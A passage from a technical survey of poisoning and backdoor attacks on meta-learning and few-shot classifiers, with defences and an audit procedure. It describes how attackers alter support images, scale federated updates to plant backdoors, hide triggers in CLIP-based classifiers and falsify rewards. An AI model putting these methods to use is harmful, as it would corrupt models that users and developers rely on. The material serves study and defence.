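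The protection depends on training against the right kind of attacker. In the bandit problem, Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, a second transformer that chooses its changes based on what the learner has done so far. Against it, the model trained on simple attackers had a regret of 88.1, little better than the undefended model's 97.9. Training against adaptive attackers reduced the regret to 37.1, but raised the regret without an attack to 21.3. Under random alterations, which should be easier to resist, the model trained on simple attackers had a slightly higher regret than the undefended model (38.7 versus 37.2).

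Adversarial training also needs clean environments and examples of the best action for each task. When the second-best action replaced the best one in 30% of those examples, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. Such examples are much harder to get for a MAML policy, which usually learns from rewards because nobody can supply the best actions.

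## Attacks on examples and contributors in few-shot classification

An attacker can also corrupt a few-shot classifier through the labelled images it learns from. Unlike the reward attacks on meta policies, most of these attacks take place after meta-training and leave the initialisation as it was. They differ in who alters what, and when:

| Attacker | What the attacker alters | When | What goes wrong |
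|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier of support samples | Images, so that the adapted model fails | After meta-training | One task |
| Contributor to shared training | The update that goes to the central server | During meta-training | The initialisation, and so later tasks |
| Supplier of a few-shot data set | Images, so that a hidden trigger controls the adapted model | After meta-training | One task, but only on images with the trigger |

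### Altered support images

Xu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily*, attacked trained MAML classifiers on tasks with five classes and five images of each. The attacker knew θ and the adaptation procedure, and could alter up to ten of the 25 support images, but all the labels stayed correct. Each pixel could change by at most 30% of its range on Omniglot and 8/255 on MiniImagenet, or about 3%, which people don't notice.

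The attacker chooses the changes with much the same calculation as the meta-gradient, but differentiates with respect to the pixels instead of θ. For one inner update and one support image x, the gradient of the loss after adaptation is

−α∇ₓ(∇L(θ; x) · v),

where v is the gradient of that loss at θ', held constant. This resembles the shortcut for Hessian-vector products, so any program that can train MAML can also compute the attack. The attacker doesn't have the test images, and estimates the loss on the clean originals of the support images instead. A greedy search picks the images to alter, adding whichever one does the most damage.

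The accuracies on new, unaltered images were:

| Support images altered | MiniImagenet, 1 inner step | MiniImagenet, 10 inner steps | Omniglot, 1 inner step | Omniglot, 10 inner steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.5% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 56.6% | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 51.2% | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 40.6% | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 22.8% | 61.4% | 62.4% |
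| None, random initialisation | 23.4% | 27.5% | 46.6% | 54.4% |

Random changes of the same size lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point, so the damage comes from how the changes are chosen, not from their size. The MiniImagenet figures cover only tasks on which MAML originally scored above 55%.

On MiniImagenet, ten altered images reduced MAML to about the level of a random initialisation. Xu and colleagues present this as a general conclusion, but on Omniglot MAML stayed 8 to 15 points ahead of the random start, although the attacker could change each pixel about ten times as much. Extra inner steps gave some protection on MiniImagenet, where one altered image lowered accuracy by 15 points after one step and 10 points after ten. The benefit on Omniglot was small. The results are averages over 100 test tasks, reported without error margins.

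A narrower attack targets a single class. When the attacker altered all five support images of one class, the adapted model recognised only about 10% of new images of that class. Altering images of a different class also worked, especially with one inner step. For example, altering pictures of dogs could make the model fail on cats.

Xu and colleagues also attacked two other meta-learners. SNAIL, which reads the support samples as a sequence, was vulnerable to both kinds of single-class attack. Prototypical networks average the features of each class's support images and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. Direct attacks on a class damaged them badly, but attacks through another class had almost no effect, probably because altering one class's images moves only that class's average. In MAML, the inner update changes parameters that all the classes share.

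### How accuracy can fall below chance

Random guessing among five classes would score 20%, so a model that scores 16.2% performs worse than chance. It has learned real differences between the classes but associated them with the wrong labels.

A classifier with two classes and one feature f shows how a minority of the images can cause this. Suppose f is 1 for images of class A and −1 for images of class B, and the model answers A whenever w × f is positive. Starting from w = 0, the inner update adds up a contribution from each support image. A clean image contributes 1, which pushes w in the right direction, and an altered image contributes −2 because the attacker has distorted its feature. With five images, the totals are:

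- no altered images: 5, so the model is always right
- one altered image: 4 − 2 = 2, so it is still always right
- two altered images: 3 − 4 = −1, so it is always wrong

Accuracy drops from 100% to 0%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Neither altered image could do this alone, so an attacker gains from designing them together.

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, measured that gain. Their main experiments concern Simple CNAPs, a meta-learner that uses a second network to adapt to the support set, without gradient steps. This network adjusts the feature extractor, the part of the classifier that turns images into features. The attacker altered a fifth of the support images in every class, by at most 5% of the pixel range. The joint attack optimised all the changes together, through the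 adaptation process. A simpler attack altered each image separately to fool a model that had already adapted, then put those images into the support set.

| Image collection | No attack | Separately altered images | Jointly altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 42.8% | 14.8% |
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 65.3% | 7.2% |
| Flowers | 89.1% | 78.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 51.8% | 13.5% |
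| MNIST | 90.3% | 85.8% | 68.9% |

These accuracies are for images not used to design the attack. On the images used to design it, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 1.6%, below the 10% expected from guessing among its ten classes. Oldewage and colleagues report only that the outcomes for MAML were similar, so the figures from Xu and colleagues remain the better evidence for MAML.

Accuracy can fall this low even when the images are unaltered. In *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021) searched 400 ordinary photographs per class for the worst support set, replacing one image at a time. With five examples per class on MiniImagenet, MAML's accuracy was 57.7% on average, 10.2% with the worst set they found and 79.6% with the best. With one example per class, the worst set gave 6.1%. Five other meta-learners were about as sensitive, including some that adapt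 only their last layer. Agarwal and colleagues point out that such a layer may have thousands of inputs but only five examples to fit.

Ten examples per class raised MAML's worst accuracy to 20.9%, about the level of guessing. Bad support sets are rare, and the search needed the trained model and many labelled test images. Still, the result means an auditor can't treat a very low score as proof of tampering. An attacker with the same access could also do great damage just by choosing which genuine images to supply, and a check for altered pixels would not detect this.

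### Why joint attacks transfer poorly

All of these attacks require access to the trained model. An attacker without this access would have to design the images on a substitute model and hope they also work on the real one. Oldewage and colleagues found that their joint attack did not transfer well between models, although they had expected it to because images that fool one ordinary classifier often fool others.

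They tested this on CIFAR-100 with half of the support images altered by up to 30% of the pixel range. They call changes of this size "mostly imperceptible", though the limit is six times the one in their main experiment. Accuracy fell from 54.5% to 3.6% on the model used to design the attack, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on a version of Simple CNAPs with a different feature extractor. Separately altered images reduced the second model's accuracy about as much, to 29.9%. In a test on ImageNet with a limit of 10%, the separately altered images were more effective, cutting the second model's accuracy from 45.7% to 35.7%, while the joint attack cut it only to 41.8%.

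The two-class example suggests a reason. The joint attack works there because the altered images outweigh the clean ones, but only narrowly. If each altered image contributed −1 instead of −2 under another feature extractor, the total would be 3 − 2 = 1 and the model would classify correctly again. The balance also depends on the clean images, which the attacker may not know.

Oldewage and colleagues tried to improve the transfer in four ways:

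- They relabelled the substitute's support images with the real model's predictions, to bring the two models' class boundaries closer together. Accuracy under the joint attack fell to 19.2%, but the simpler attack improved almost as much, to 21.4%.
- They started the joint attack from separately altered images, which didn't help.
- They varied the clean images during the design, so that the attack would depend less on any particular ones. This didn't help either.
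- They randomly switched off some of the substitute's task-specific adjustments, which helped slightly.

None of these gave the joint attack a significant advantage over the simpler one. The paper concludes that poor transfer prevents the joint attack from being used in practice, but an attacker wouldn't need transfer if the real model were public.

An earlier version of the work, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2021), also proposes a defence, which is to train the meta-learner on attacked examples. According to the abstract, this makes it significantly more robust to both poisoned support sets and altered test images.

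### A malicious contributor to shared training

In federated learning, users send parameter changes, called updates, to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. An attacker who joins as a user can therefore alter the shared initialisation. Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, studied this attack on Reptile. It doesn't exploit anything specific to Reptile, so it would probably work on MAML too, but they didn't test that.

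The attacker plants a backdoor, which makes the model misclassify particular inputs while it otherwise behaves normally. On MiniImagenet, the attacker added a small visual marker to pictures of yawls, a type of sailing boat, and labelled them as Arctic foxes. Classes change from task to task, so the backdoor can affect only users whose task includes Arctic foxes. An attacker could plant several backdoors to raise the chance of affecting a user.

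The federation had four users, and the server combined three updates in each round. After honest users trained the model to high accuracy, the attacker took part in one round and multiplied its update by three. If the server weights the three updates equally, this cancels the averaging, so the shared model moves almost all the way to the attacker's version.

Immediately afterwards, the model assigned about 80% of the marked images to the attacker's class on Omniglot, while its accuracy on new classes fell by only about one point. On MiniImagenet, accuracy on new classes dropped from about 60% to 50%, which an attentive developer would notice. Honest users then continued training for 50 rounds on Omniglot and 100 on MiniImagenet. Chen, Babakniya and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-learning*, added a test on photographs of celebrities from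 the CelebA collection, also with 100 further rounds. The backdoor's success rates were:

| Data set | Marked images | After the attack | After further honest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | The attacker's own | about 80% | 50% |
| | New ones | about 80% | 50% |
| MiniImagenet | The attacker's own | 75% | 70% |
| | New ones | 50% | 43% |
| CelebA | The attacker's own | 98% | 73% |
| | New ones | 90% | 67% |

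The attacker's own images are the ones it trained on, and the new images show the same class with the same marker. Each task has five classes, so chance alone would give a success rate of 20%.

The backdoor faded much more slowly than the damage in the earlier single-task example, where training on clean data reversed the attack's change to the same parameter. Honest users' images don't contain the marker, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor. It made little difference whether honest users had previously trained on correctly labelled pictures of the backdoor class. The attack became clearly weaker only when such pictures were also among the support samples for the final task. In that case, its success rate on new marked images fell to 25% on MiniImagenet and 40% on Omniglot after the additional rounds.

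Running ten times the usual number of adaptation steps also failed to remove the backdoor. When the support samples included no images of the backdoor class, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 80% on Omniglot and at about 75% and 50% on MiniImagenet.

The attack took more work than its single update suggests. For MiniImagenet, the attacker trained on 150,000 batches of tasks before sending the update. Three honest users training on 100 batches each per round would complete only 30,000 in 100 rounds, so much longer honest training might have removed more of the attack's effect. One attacker among four users is also an unusually large share. The attack worked about as well on CelebA with eight users, but in a federation of thousands the attacker would have to multiply its update far more and would be easier to detect.

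### Classifying by similarity to local examples

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that each user applies alone. The user keeps the shared model's feature extractor but discards its final decision layer. A matching network then labels each new image by its similarity to the user's own examples. The user trains the weights used in this comparison locally, so the attacker can't set them.

The feature extractor may still contain the backdoor. The user therefore mixes its parameters with random ones before fine-tuning:

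θ_new = 0.3θ + 0.7θ_random.

On Omniglot, this defence reduced the backdoor's success to about 20%, the level of chance, and accuracy on new classes stayed above 96%. On MiniImagenet, the backdoor's success also fell to about 20%, but accuracy on new classes, which was 60% before the attack and 50% after it, fell to about 35%. On CelebA, the defence lowered accuracy by about ten points and reduced the backdoor's success only from nearly 100% to about 50%.

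Much of the protection seems to come from the random parameters. Mixing them in and then using ordinary fine-tuning, without the comparison, reduced the backdoor's success to about 30% on MiniImagenet. On CelebA, this reduced it to 20% to 30%, which was better than the full defence, but accuracy fell further. The proportions also matter, since the backdoor survived on Omniglot and CelebA when the user kept 60% of the shared parameters instead of 30%. A user who doesn't know whether there is a backdoor has no obvious way to find the right proportion.

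Chen and colleagues compared this with a server-side defence that takes the median of the users' updates for each parameter instead of their average. It stopped the attack on MiniImagenet and CelebA with a minor loss of accuracy. With three updates, a single attacker can't move the median outside the range between the two honest values, however large the attacker's value is. The test used an attacker who made no attempt to stay within that range, so it doesn't show how well the median would work against a subtler one.

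Using the median also reduces privacy, because the server has to inspect each user's update, which can reveal the training data. Some federations therefore encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their sum, which rules out the median but not the local defence. Where users trust the server, the median is clearly the better choice on this evidence.

### A hidden trigger in a few-shot data set

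An attacker can also plant a backdoor without taking part in meta-training. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the user adapts a clean initialisation on images from an untrustworthy source. The attacker wants the adapted model to work normally except on images with the trigger, a small patch that makes it choose the attacker's class.

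Backdoor attacks designed for large data sets run into two problems in few-shot classification. In a task with five classes of five images each, altering one image per class affects 20% of the data, and a user looking through the 25 images can easily spot a wrong label or a strange patch. The model also tends to learn either the normal classes or the trigger, since it has too few images to learn both.

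Liu and colleagues propose an attack, FLBA, that deals with these problems in two stages. The attacker first designs a trigger whose features differ greatly from those of normal images, so that the model can learn it from few examples. The attacker then makes small changes to all the support images, again at most 8/255 per pixel, that move the features of the chosen class closer to those of the trigger and the features of the other classes further away. The labels remain correct, and the trigger never appears in the support set.

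Liu and colleagues compared FLBA with seven earlier attacks on MiniImagenet, using three learners. One of the learners, Baseline++, pretrains a network in the ordinary way and then trains a new last layer.

| Learner | Attack | Trigger success | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | None | 18.1% | 65.2% |
| | Most successful earlier attack (TUAP) | 77.1% | 58.6% |
| | FLBA | 81.2% | 63.6% |
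| Baseline++ | None | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| | Most successful earlier attack (Refool) | 69.8% | 65.3% |
| | FLBA | 89.1% | 65.5% |
| Prototypical network | None | 17.3% | 69.9% |
| | Most successful earlier attack (Blended) | 21.1% | 50.5% |
| | FLBA | 60.1% | 61.6% |

The paper presents the earlier attacks as ineffective in few-shot learning, but on MAML one of them came within about four points of FLBA's success rate. FLBA's main advantages there are that it lowers accuracy on normal images less and that the user can't see the trigger in the data. Prototypical networks were more resistant, probably because they don't train on the support set.

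The backdoor persisted in further tests, mostly on Baseline++. The trigger still worked more than 80% of the time after ten epochs of fine-tuning on the clean original images, and 77.5% of the time after the same fine-tuning on clean images from another data set. Changing the images' brightness, contrast or colour made almost no difference. FLBA scored only 0.67 on Neural Cleanse, a standard detection method that flags models scoring above 2.

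The attack requires considerable access, since the attacker has to supply the whole support set, know which pretrained model the user will adapt, and later put the patch on the test images. Altering only the images of the chosen class reduced the success rate on Baseline++ from 89.1% to 54.0%. When the attacker designed the images on a different network from the user's, the rate fell to about 20%, which is no better than chance. Designing them on several networks at once raised it to just over 40%. As with the joint attack of Oldewage and colleagues, poor transfer is the main obstacle.

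That obstacle disappears when the user builds on a public model, because the attacker can download the same one. Liu and colleagues tested FLBA on four image encoders from CLIP, a public model pretrained on pictures and text, and the attack succeeded between 81.8% and 99.9% of the time. In the most successful case, accuracy on normal images was still 95.4%. Better features therefore did not prevent the attack, and Liu and colleagues suggest that these features made it easier by letting the trigger stand further apart from normal images.

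### From MAML to foundation models

Most of the attacks on MAML described here used small, older networks. Few-shot image classifiers increasingly start from large pretrained models (foundation models) such as CLIP, keep the features fixed and fit only a simple classifier on top. The MAML accuracies above are a poor guide to these newer systems. The underlying weakness remains, because the newer systems still depend on a few examples.

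Recent papers also use meta-learning as a tool for attackers more than as a target:

- *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) uses meta-gradients, computed through a model's training process, to find the changes to a network of connections that would do the most harm.
- *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) targets models that keep adapting during use. The attacker practises on many randomly drawn tasks, so that the altered samples cause one chosen error while other predictions stay the same.
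- *Pmeta-TLA* (2026) uses training in the style of MAML to plant backdoors with several triggers in speech classifiers.

Defences have changed more. In 2020, Chen and colleagues had only experimental evidence that their defence worked, and a cleverer attack might overturn that evidence. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) introduced the first defence for few-shot classification with a mathematical guarantee against poisoned support samples. For each class, the defence measures the distance between the features of a new image and those of every support image. It then drops an equal number of the largest and smallest distances, averages the rest, and picks the class with the lowest average.

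Suppose the five support images of the correct class lie at distances 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 from a new image. Dropping the two smallest and two largest distances leaves 3. If an attacker replaces the images at distances 2 and 3 with ones at distance 100, the plain average jumps from 3.4 to 42.4, but the trimmed value rises only to 5. As long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the images in a class, the trimmed value stays within the range of the clean distances. FCert uses such limits to calculate, for each new image, how many support samples an attacker could replace without changing the answer. The guarantee holds for any change to the images or their labels, even if the attacker knows the whole system.

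In tests with the foundation models CLIP and DINOv2, FCert was as accurate as existing few-shot methods when there was no attack. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) considers the same kind of attacker for models that also use language.

FCert's guarantee doesn't extend to MAML, because the inner update has no comparable limit on the influence of one image. FCert also assumes that the foundation model is clean, so it wouldn't remove a backdoor that a contributor planted during training. With one or two examples per class, FCert has nothing to trim, so it gives no guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover FLBA either, because that attack alters every image in the support set.

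## Making meta-training robust and checking for manipulation

A developer can try to make MAML robust by changing the samples within each task, the choice of tasks, or the rewards on which the model adapts. Most published methods prepare a model for altered inputs or unusually hard tasks after deployment. They assume nobody has manipulated the meta-training data, so a developer who doubts the data also has to check them.

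### Adversarial training on support and query samples

Adversarial training replaces clean training examples with altered ones that raise the loss as much as possible within a set limit. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, then brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it. In MAML, the developer has to decide whether to alter the support samples, the query samples or both.

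Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, recommend altering only the query samples. Their method, adversarial querying, adapts the model on clean support images, attacks the query images using the adapted parameters θ', and computes the outer update on the altered images. They reason that the query loss represents performance in use, so if an attacker will alter the images the adapted model classifies, training should alter the query images too.

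The comparison used tasks with five classes and five examples of each. In the attacked columns, a 20-step attack changes each pixel of the test images by up to 8/255 of its range, and the support images are clean. ADML, an earlier method from 2018, trains against attacks in both updates.

| Training | MiniImagenet, clean | MiniImagenet, attacked | Omniglot, clean | Omniglot, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
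| Ordinary MAML | 60.3% | 0.03% | 97.1% | 82.3% |
| Altered query samples | 33.5% | 23.1% | 97.3% | 95.9% |
| Altered query and support samples | 30.0% | 22.6% | 95.6% | 77.7% |
| ADML | 47.8% | 18.5% | 97.3% | 94.2% |

On Omniglot, adversarial querying protects the model without reducing clean accuracy. On MiniImagenet, it cuts clean accuracy by almost half and leaves accuracy under attack only slightly above the 20% expected from guessing. With one example per class, clean accuracy was only 21.4%, so that model had learned almost nothing.

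Altering the support samples as well during meta-training made little difference on MiniImagenet but removed the protection on Omniglot. The Omniglot result resembles the earlier example in which only the support samples were false, because in both cases training fits θ to an inner update that the user doesn't repeat. When the user also adapted on adversarially altered support images, the protection returned, with 95.7% accuracy under attack. Using adversarial training only during adaptation raised ordinary MAML's accuracy under attack on MiniImagenet to just 1.6%.

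Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, reduce the cost by keeping the clean query loss and adding a second term:

clean query loss + γ × loss on altered query samples.

Adversarial querying corresponds to an infinite γ, whereas they use 0.2. Their main tests use one example per class and a limit of 2/255, compared with 8/255 above, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

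| Training on MiniImagenet | Clean | Attacked | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | 43.6% | 3.2% | 42 |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% | 52 |
| Combined loss | 40.9% | 22.9% | 54 |
| Combined loss, one-step attack | 40.8% | 23.0% | 44 |
| Combined loss, only the head adapts | 37.5% | 22.7% | 36 |

Compared with adversarial querying, the combined loss lowers attacked accuracy by two points but raises clean accuracy by eleven. A one-step attack works as well as the ten-step one and adds only two minutes per epoch. Wang and colleagues also found that robust training in both the inner and outer updates gave nearly the same attacked accuracy as using it in the outer update alone. The best attacked accuracy was 26.8%, with a clean accuracy of 38.6%. It came from adding contrastive learning, an extra task that trains the network to give similar features to different versions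 of one image.

The two papers report opposite effects on clean accuracy from adapting only the head. For MAML trained with adversarial querying, Goldblum and colleagues found that it raised clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1% and accuracy under attack from 23.1% to 25.2%. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered clean accuracy by three points. The tests used different numbers of examples and attack sizes, so a developer should test this choice on the intended tasks.

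These accuracies don't measure resistance to poisoning, because no attacker altered the support samples. To resist such poisoning, Goldblum and colleagues' reasoning would favour the opposite design, which trains on poisoned support images and scores the model on clean query images. The 2021 defence of Oldewage and colleagues also trains on attacked examples. Adversarial training makes small changes to the images but keeps their labels, so there is no reason to expect it to help if the meta-training data already contain false labels.

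Developers can apply the same idea to policies. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) uses one such method as a baseline for drones that must avoid each other. Each MAML task is a different attack strength, and a second network alters the states the policy observes to lower the policy's expected value. The attack doesn't change the rewards, so this method doesn't address the reward attacks described earlier.

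### Training for the worst tasks

A developer can also change how much each task counts. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, replace the average loss after adaptation with the largest one:

min over θ of max over tasks i of Fᵢ(θ),

where Fᵢ(θ) is the loss on task i after the inner update. Their algorithm, TR-MAML, gives each task a weight, and the weights add up to 1. In each cycle, it moves θ to lower the weighted loss, raises each sampled task's weight in proportion to its loss, and adjusts the weights so that they again add up to 1. A neglected task therefore gains weight until the model does better on it.

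In the earlier example with a shallow and a steep task, exact MAML settles at θ = 1, where the losses after adaptation are 0.405 and 3.645. Worst-task training settles at θ = 2.5, where both losses are 2.53. The worst loss falls by 31%, but their sum rises from 4.05 to 5.06.

Collins and colleagues tested this on sine waves. Of the 100 training tasks, 95 had small amplitudes and five had amplitudes near the maximum. The test tasks covered the whole range. With five points per wave, TR-MAML reduced the error on the worst test task from 3.89 to 2.82 and raised the average error only from 1.02 to 1.09. With ten points, the error on the worst task fell from 2.57 to 1.68.

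Another experiment used Omniglot, with each alphabet as a task. With 20 characters and one example of each, TR-MAML raised accuracy on the worst new alphabet from MAML's 49.7% to 58.4%, and average accuracy from 67.6% to 74.3%. Some of the gain may come from how the alphabets were sampled. TR-MAML drew them uniformly, while MAML drew them in proportion to the number of different 20-character problems each could supply, which heavily favours large alphabets. The sine-wave test is a cleaner comparison because both methods drew tasks in the same way.

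A single task in which failure is unavoidable can dominate a worst-case objective. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) therefore maximises the average return over a chosen fraction of tasks, those with the lowest returns. This average is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). A fraction of 1 gives the ordinary average over all tasks, and a fraction close to 0 gives roughly the return on the worst task.

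The simplest version, CVaR-ML, runs a batch of tasks and trains only on those with the lowest returns. In ordinary reinforcement learning, keeping only the worst trajectories can bias the policy gradient, because changing the policy also changes the probability of those trajectories. Greenberg and colleagues prove that selecting the worst tasks avoids this bias, since the policy has no effect on which tasks come up. But training on only the worst 5% of tasks discards 95% of the data. On a half-cheetah whose mass varied between tasks, CVaR-ML's average return over the worst 5% of tasks was 38, compared with 1,072 for the learner it was meant to improve.

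Their main algorithm, RoML, instead changes which tasks it draws. After each batch, it selects the tasks with the lowest returns, roughly a fifth of the batch, and shifts the task distribution towards them. On the half-cheetah, this means drawing heavier bodies more often. The developer must know the original distribution and be able to choose tasks from it.

RoML was tested with two other meta-learners, using 30 seeds for each experiment. The average return over the worst 5% of tasks rose in all 18 comparisons. It went from 1,072 to 1,259 on the half-cheetah with varying mass, but only from 1,365 to 1,368 on an ant with a varying body. The only test with MAML involved fitting sine waves, where RoML also reduced the loss on the worst tasks. How much RoML helps a MAML policy is therefore still unknown.

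*A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm* (2023) trains MAML in two stages. It first estimates which losses belong to the worst fraction of tasks, then trains on those tasks. On sine waves, this did better than Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high losses. On MiniImagenet, the advantage was not significant.

### A false task can look like a hard one

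All these methods identify a hard task by its high loss or low return. A falsified task can also have high loss or low return, and training then emphasizes it more. Suppose an attacker moves the steep task's target from 10 to 20 in both the support and query samples. The last column gives the summed loss for a user who later adapts on clean samples.

| Target of the steep task in training | Training objective | Initialisation θ | Clean loss after adaptation |
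|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (true) | Average | 1 | 4.05 |
| 10 (true) | Worst task | 2.5 | 5.06 |
| 20 (false) | Average | 2 | 4.50 |
| 20 (false) | Worst task | 5 | 11.25 |

The attack raises the clean loss by 11% with ordinary MAML and by 122% with worst-task training. A task with random labels could do even more harm. If its loss can't fall below those of the clean tasks, worst-task training eventually gives it all the weight and stops learning from the others.

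An attacker could also manipulate which tasks RoML selects for training. Multiplying the negative rewards of an easy task by five makes it look hard. In episodes of fixed length, adding a positive constant to the rewards of a hard task makes it look easy without changing the best policy, so RoML would rarely draw it. Standardising returns doesn't prevent this. If the program ranks tasks by raw returns, the attack still works. If it standardises each task separately before ranking, every task has an average of zero and the ranking is meaningless.

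These are inferences from how the algorithms work, but there is experimental evidence from ordinary training. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and Dumitras, 2025) found that methods for identifying samples from neglected groups and giving them more weight couldn't distinguish those samples from poisoned ones. In one case, the added weight raised an attack's success from 0% to over 97%. Filters against poisoning also removed honest minority samples, which in one case reduced performance on minority groups from 55% to 41%. Combining the two approaches did not resolve the conflict.

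Even without an attacker, a few outliers can distort worst-case training. *DORO* (2021) identifies them as a direct cause of its instability and proposes a version that limits their influence. According to *Contextures* (2025), this version was much better and more stable on COMPAS, a data set whose features include race and sex. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) treats falsified training data and unfavourable test conditions as parts of one problem. For meta-learning, *Meta-Learning with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2024) describes a scheduler designed to avoid tasks with corrupted labels, and methods that learn a weight for every task or sample. It notes that such weights can reduce the effect of corrupted tasks but not eliminate it. Developers who want worst-task training should therefore check the hardest tasks by hand, since these have the most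 influence.

### Altered rewards during adaptation

The most carefully tested defence against reward manipulation is adversarial training of the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which adapts by reading its own history. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained it on 200 tasks in parallel, each with its own attacker. They then tested each model against attackers trained against a model with a different random seed, so it could not succeed by memorising the attackers it had trained with.

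Training on learned attackers protected the model better than training on random reward changes. Against attackers designed for the undefended model, training on random changes reduced regret on the five-armed bandits from about 60 to 40, while training on learned attackers reduced it to 24. The defence also worked against stronger attacks than those used in training. A model trained with an attack budget of 1 had a regret of 28.5 at a budget of 3, compared with 63.5 for the undefended model. Under random changes at a budget of 5, however, the defended model's regret was 69.8 and the undefended model's was 58.3, although the margins of error overlap.

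In a three-dimensional world where the model sees only images and has to find the right box, the defended model's average reward fell from 112.7 without an attack to 104.8 with one. The average reward for PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm that trained for 100 episodes on each task, fell from 123.5 to 83.5.

Much of the training design should carry over to MAML, though the experiments don't test this. In a simulator, a developer can alter the support rewards, let the policy adapt on them, and compute the outer update from true query rewards. The slower-learner defence already works this way when only the support rewards are attacked. The training design adds to it a separate attacker for each task and a test against attackers from other seeds.

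DPT's transformer can learn to discount a suspicious reward, such as a 3 when all averages lie between 0 and 1. This ability probably won't carry over to MAML, whose inner update follows a fixed formula. Meta-training can change θ, but it can't make the update discard a reward. With raw returns, a false reward of 100 has a hundred times the influence of a reward of 1.

The developer could limit that influence by clipping rewards to their possible range, but this may not be enough to protect training. If an attacker multiplies the moving point's rewards by −39.56, clipping turns every altered reward into 0, the highest possible true reward, so the inner gradient becomes zero and the policy doesn't adapt. In the two-task example, the equivalent attack with δ = 0 still gives a clean loss of 32.85, compared with 40.34 without clipping and 4.05 without an attack. Clipping would mainly help by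 making the attack easy to notice, since the support batch would be full of zeros.

Adversarial training of this kind protects a model that later adapts on false rewards, but not one whose training rewards were already false.

### Defences from 2026

Work in 2026 has approached the problem from ordinary reinforcement learning and from continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another. The idea that this work could apply to MAML is an inference.

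*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy against the worst rewards within a given distance of the true ones. Some reward changes, known as potential-based shaping, don't affect which policy is best, so the method excludes them from the adversary's search for the worst rewards. The resulting policies did better in the worst case than those from standard robust training. A version for MAML would still need to search some changes that preserve the best policy. For example, multiplying rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, but it does change the size of the inner step.

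*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes a defense that tries to detect poisoned tasks and discard them. In one experiment, the attacker poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, and discarding the detected tasks gave performance comparable to that of training without an attack. The paper also notes that poisoning often doesn't show in overall accuracy. Removing whole tasks would suit MAML, which computes a separate update for each task, but a filter could also remove tasks that are merely rare.

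In *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026), the agent monitors the stability of its learning, pauses learning when it becomes unreliable, and resumes it later. This might catch an attack that makes training erratic. It would be less likely to catch the earlier attack with δ = 2, in which the learner's own loss falls steadily after an initial jump.

### An audit procedure

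An auditor can combine four checks, because each one misses manipulations that another may reveal.

| Check | What it should reveal | What it would miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where each batch came from | Samples or rewards that someone changed after collection | Changes made before the record; genuine samples chosen for their harmful effect | Inference |
| Compare support and query statistics | A reward factor on one batch only; reversed signs; unusual episodes | The same change in both batches; small changes in noisy rewards | Inference from the worked examples |
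| Test clean adaptation on trusted tasks | Damage to the initialisation, whatever its cause | Backdoors whose trigger is absent; damage to other kinds of task | Used to measure the reward attacks on MAML; supported by tests in continual learning |
| Repeat training with other seeds | A bad result due to chance | Poisoning that is the same in every run | Standard practice; its use against poisoning is an inference |

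The record should contain the task, the random seed, the parameters that produced the batch, its role as a support or query batch, and the rewards as the environment returned them. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the data do, reveals later alterations if the auditor stores it where an attacker can't replace it. In a simulator, the auditor can also replay the recorded states and actions in a trusted copy and recompute the rewards. For the moving point, checking one step away from the goal is enough to detect rewards scaled by a factor of 1.11.

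The auditor should compare support and query rewards before the program standardises them, since standardising hides a uniform scaling factor. Support and query returns differ even without manipulation, because the adapted policy performs better, so the auditor should compare rewards for similar states and actions. The auditor should also check each batch separately, because a factor that alternates between 0 and 2 leaves the overall average unchanged.

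Small factors are hard to find in noisy rewards. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of half the average reward, and the auditor wants a 2% difference to stand out by three standard errors. Each of the two groups then needs about 11,000 independent rewards. Rewards within one trajectory are usually related, so the auditor would need more of them.

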